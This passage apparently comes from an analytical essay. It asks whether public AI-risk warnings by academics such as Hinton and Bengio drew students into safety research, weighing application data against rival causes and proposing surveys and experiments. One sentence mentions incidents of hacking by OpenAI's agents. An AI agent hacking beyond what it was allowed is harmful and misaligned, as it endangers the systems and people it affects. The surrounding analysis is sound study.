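The endorsements more plausibly changed what people felt free to say. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who initiated the May statement, told Canadian members of Parliament that extinction risk had been a taboo topic for most of Krueger's time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. The stated aims of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* are to make severe risks easier to discuss and to create common knowledge that many experts take them seriously. Common knowledge means that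 everyone knows something and knows that the others know it.

After such a widely reported statement, a doctoral applicant can assume that the reviewer has also heard of it, and may mention safety even if neither has changed their mind about the risk. More applications would then mention safety without the statement having drawn anyone into the field.

Krueger initiated the statement and so is not a neutral witness to its importance. Krueger also reports having talked about the risk at every opportunity for over a decade, and still became a professor. The taboo may have mattered more to less determined people, whose accounts are missing here because they don't end up testifying to Parliament.

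Timing is the best evidence that students changed what they applied for. MATS's summer applicant pool grew by 157% in the year after the warnings, and the share of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. But MATS had added many mentors by then, and the first applicant pool after the warnings was slightly smaller than the one before.

Warnings can also put students off AI altogether. Ng writes that high school students taking Kira Learning courses had heard that AI might lead to human extinction and did not want to be part of that. He gives no numbers, and his investment firm has a stake in Kira. If many students reacted this way, safety's share of the field would rise even if no more students chose to work on it. Suppose 1,000 students a year would enter machine learning, 20 of them to work on safety. If the warnings deterred 100 of the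 others, safety's share would rise from 2.0% to 2.2%, still with 20 students.

Some students who moved into safety research might otherwise have worked in mainstream machine learning. Hinton addressed his 2024 appeal to researchers, and machine learning students are the most likely to care what two of the most cited computer scientists think. About a fifth of one MATS cohort said they would have taken technology jobs outside alignment if they had not joined the programme. But Hinton was also on the evening news, where physicists and law students could hear him, and any of them who moved into safety research did not come from mainstream machine learning.

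Concern about AI can bring people into machine learning. Krueger first learned about deep learning from Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and concluded that it might lead to superintelligence within a few decades. Already worried about extinction, Krueger went to Montreal to study under Bengio and find out what the experts thought. Hinton and Bengio shaped Krueger's career as teachers, more than ten years before they warned about the risks of AI.

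### Persuasion, respectability and supervision

A prominent academic who takes a public stance can persuade students that the danger is real. They can also make the subject respectable, so that a professor agrees to supervise a safety thesis or a family stops objecting to an unusual career. Even without a public stance, an academic can recruit doctoral students by supervising them and finding the money to pay them.

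Bengio has done all of this, which makes his influence hard to interpret. LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and hoped to have 100 within a year (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Its researchers also mentor at MATS, and one of them is a postdoc under Bengio. A student who wanted to work with Bengio would have done mainstream deep learning in 2018, but today might well do safety research, because Bengio now works on it. This would be a real diversion, but it would have happened even if he had not publicised his change of direction.

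Hinton's influence is closer to purely public than Bengio's, because he has retired from his professorship and left his research post at Google. He does advise an institute at Toronto that works on AI safety, and he is using his Nobel money to set up a prize for young researchers at NeurIPS, but he has far fewer jobs and doctoral places to offer than Bengio. If new safety researchers credited Hinton as often as Bengio, persuasion or respectability would be the more likely explanation for the two men's influence, whereas supervision and jobs would be more likely if they mostly credited Bengio.

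There is least evidence on whether prominent academics drew students in by making safety research more respectable. Hinton expected the Nobel Prize to "make people take me more seriously" when he talked about AI risk, and he was probably right. Nobody is known to have asked supervisors or parents whether the prize changed their attitude to safety research. Supervisors would be easy to study. Departments could count how many professors had agreed to supervise a safety thesis before May 2023, how many did so in the next three years, and how many of those doing so for the first time had already worked on anything similar.

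Safety researchers have also influenced famous academics. Hinton says that Roger Grosse, an AI safety researcher in his old department, convinced him to go public. A Toronto student who took up safety research in 2024 may have done so because of Hinton or because of Grosse, who was making the case within the department before Hinton spoke out.

Shared funding makes the academics' influence even harder to isolate, because the same funders support both their warnings and the places students apply for. University of Toronto's *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* describes a gift from the Good Ventures foundation that supports Hinton's work as a "global ambassador for AI safety". Good Ventures is also the main source of the money that Coefficient Giving distributes to MATS, BlueDot and Kairos. LawZero's early donors included Coefficient Giving, under its old name, and the Future of Life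 Institute, which published the pause letter and has paid for safety doctorates. When these funders have more to spend, warnings, places and applications are all likely to increase, even if the warnings don't influence any students.

### Rival explanations

ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, two weeks before the pause letter. The letter also publicized GPT-4, since its central demand was a pause on training anything more powerful. Students could try these systems and draw their own conclusions.

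Patriquin describes Bengio trying ChatGPT in early 2023, impressed by its command of language and alarmed by where the technology was heading. Bengio attributes his change of direction that year to the rapid progress of private laboratories. ChatGPT may therefore have alarmed both Bengio and the students. If so, his warnings and their applications would have come close together even if none of the students had heard of him.

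Other causes grew later. Companies began to pay fellows well, foundations gave more money, and new programmes drew applications simply by opening. More recently, there have been visible incidents, including hacking by OpenAI's agents, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026 received enormous publicity. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls Coxon "the media darling of the moment" and rejects Coxon's warning that humans might not be here in five years. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and was not a prominent academic, so any students who responded to that warning would not be evidence that prominent academics drew students in.

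| Explanation | What it predicts, apart from more safety applications |
|---|---|
| Warnings by academics | Larger increases where students know and respect the academics |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Applications to mainstream machine learning rise too |
| Pay and new programmes | Increases begin when a programme opens or raises its stipend |
| Incidents and resignations | Increases follow the incidents, even when no academic has spoken |

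A rise in applications after May 2023 cannot separate these explanations. Take an invented programme with one round a year, which had 300 applicants in October 2022 and 900 in October 2023. ChatGPT, GPT-4, the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement all came between the two rounds. If w is the number of applicants the warnings added, g the number the new models added, and r the contribution of everything else, then:

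w + g + r = 900 − 300 = 600

The warnings may account for all 600 or for none, and the total would be the same either way. Later rounds do not separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, because students in 2024 and 2025 had been exposed to both.

The effects may not be separable, even in principle. Perhaps Hinton's warning convinced students only because they had used ChatGPT, and they worried about ChatGPT only once Hinton had explained why they should. Then none of the 600 extra applicants would have applied if either had been missing. Hinton and ChatGPT would each have caused the whole rise, and adding their effects together would give 1,200 extra applicants instead of 600.

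### Tests around later endorsements

Endorsements that did not coincide with the release of a famous new model are better evidence than those of 2023 about whether academics drew students in. They are also more useful if they came without job offers and shortly before an application deadline.

| Endorsement | Nearby application dates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 29 March 2023 | MATS opened on 8 April | GPT-4 was two weeks old |
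| Hinton's departure, news on 1 May 2023 | MATS closed on 7 May | Most applicants had probably decided already |
| Nobel Prize, 8 October 2024 | Most MATS deadlines on 6 October; American doctoral deadlines in December | The prize also celebrated neural networks |
| LawZero, 3 June 2025 | MATS's next winter round | It created jobs |
| Senate briefing, 16 September 2026 | MATS's winter 2027 round closed that month | Coxon's resignation, and a longer form |

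MATS could test the effect of Hinton's departure by checking how many of the 461 applicants for summer 2023 started their forms after 1 May. Many people apply in the last week of any round, so MATS would need to compare that number with the last week of other rounds. The test would miss anyone who couldn't change their plans and answer difficult questions within six days, but Hinton would be the obvious explanation for a clear excess.

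Hinton's Nobel Prize offers a better test. The Nobel committee set the announcement date in advance, so the timing did not depend on a model release, and Hinton used the occasion to ask young researchers to work on safety. Most of MATS's application deadlines for winter 2024–25 fell two days before the announcement, so those applicants make a good baseline. However, the president of the University of Toronto expected the prize to help the university attract "great students" in general, and some of them may have come to build neural networks. The test should therefore compare applications to safety programs with applications to mainstream machine learning programs.

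The public figures allow only a crude comparison. Completed applications to MATS rose 48% between the winter rounds of 2024–25 and 2025–26, or about 26% if the earlier count left out people who had applied in the spring. Completed applications to ELLIS, the European doctoral programme in machine learning, rose 43% between the same two years. Judging by these figures, the prize did little to draw students to safety in particular.

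The summer rounds suggest the opposite. MATS's first-stage applicants rose by about 87% between the summers of 2024 and 2025, while registrations with ELLIS hardly changed in the autumn of the prize. But the 87% depends on an estimate, and completed MATS applications rose by only 23%. It is also unclear how long students take to act on a speech. A researcher who allows a few weeks will compare different rounds from one who allows a year, and may reach the opposite conclusion, so researchers should choose the delay before they look at the numbers.

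### Comparing departments

If prominent academics influence students, the effect should be strongest near them. Toronto and Montreal could be compared with universities that have equally good machine learning departments but no famous professor who warns about AI. What matters is the change in each place. Suppose the share of doctoral applicants who mention safety rises from 2% to 8% at Toronto and from 2% to 5% elsewhere. The excess at Toronto is then three percentage points:

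(8 − 2) − (5 − 2) = 3

With 3,000 applicants, that would be 90 people. But some of them would have chosen Toronto because Grosse and David Duvenaud, another safety researcher there, could supervise them, so the comparison would mix the effect of Hinton's public stance with the effect of available supervisors.

Toronto undergraduates applying elsewhere would be a better group to study. MATS, where a place does not depend on having a supervisor at Toronto, could count applicants by undergraduate university and see whether the number from Toronto grew faster after 2023 than the number from similar universities. Grosse's teaching would still affect the result, and the test would miss the influence Hinton had on students everywhere through the news, so finding no difference would not prove that Hinton had no effect.

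Researchers could use the same method to test whether sceptics keep students away, by comparing the change in applications from New York University, where LeCun is a professor, with the change from similar universities.

An experiment could avoid most of these problems. A group of universities could email their machine learning students an advertisement for a safety fellowship, with Hinton's 2024 appeal in half of the emails, chosen at random. Suppose 1% of students would normally apply and the appeal raised this to 1.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the experiment would need about 7,700 students in each half:

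(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700

A single university rarely has that many machine learning students. The experiment would also measure only the effect of a reminder, since many of the students would already know what Hinton thinks. Still, it would show more clearly than any before-and-after comparison whether his name can get people to apply.

### A standard question

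Fellowships could also ask applicants directly, with the same wording everywhere. The order of the questions matters, because applicants who see Hinton's name on a form are more likely to credit him. One workable version would be:

1. In which month and year did you first seriously consider working on AI safety?
2. What influenced you most? (No options given.)
3. Did anything a well-known researcher said in public decide the matter for you? If so, who was it?
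4. If you had never come across it, what would you most likely be applying for now? (AI safety; machine learning without a safety aim; another field; nothing.)

Programmes should ask separately about teachers and supervisors, so that Bengio's own students are not counted as people who read about him. They should send the questions after making admissions decisions and make clear that the answers cannot affect whether someone gets a place. Otherwise, applicants may name whomever they think the mentors admire. Programmes should also survey rejected applicants, because they make up most of the demand.

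Mainstream programmes such as ELLIS would also need to ask applicants whether prominent academics influenced their choice of field. Some may have considered safety research until LeCun or Ng persuaded them against it, and others may have chosen neural networks because Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work on them. Both groups would have to be subtracted from any estimate of how much prominent academics increased interest in safety research.

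### From answers to diverted students

Suppose, as an invented example, that several safety programmes receive 6,000 applications in a year and that 10% of applicants name an academic's public statement as decisive. After accounting for the applicants' other answers, the estimate of how many students academics had diverted would be well below 600.

| Step | People left |
|---|---|
| Remove duplicates from the 6,000 applications | 3,000 |
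| Name an academic's public statement as decisive (10%) | 300 |
| Had not considered safety research before that statement (60%) | 180 |
| Would otherwise have gone into mainstream machine learning (40%) | 72 |
| Enter AI safety research within two years (one in six) | 12 |

Twelve people a year is a fiftieth of the first estimate. The largest reduction comes at the last step, because people rejected by every safety programme have not entered the field, though the 72 would still belong in a count of demand.

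The answers would also contain errors in both directions. If interviews showed that a quarter of the 12 had been interested in safety earlier than they remembered, nine would remain. Other people may have entered the field because a professor had become more willing to supervise them, without knowing that Bengio had changed the professor's mind. If there were one such person for every two who named an academic, the 12 would become 18. The form would miss these people, but a survey of supervisors might find them.

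Diverting 12 students from mainstream machine learning to AI safety research doesn't necessarily add 12 researchers to AI safety. If the number of places is fixed, they take places that 12 other applicants would have had. Suppose four of those applicants go into mainstream machine learning instead, and the other eight return to physics, software or policy. Mainstream machine learning then loses a net eight people, and AI safety research has as many researchers as before.
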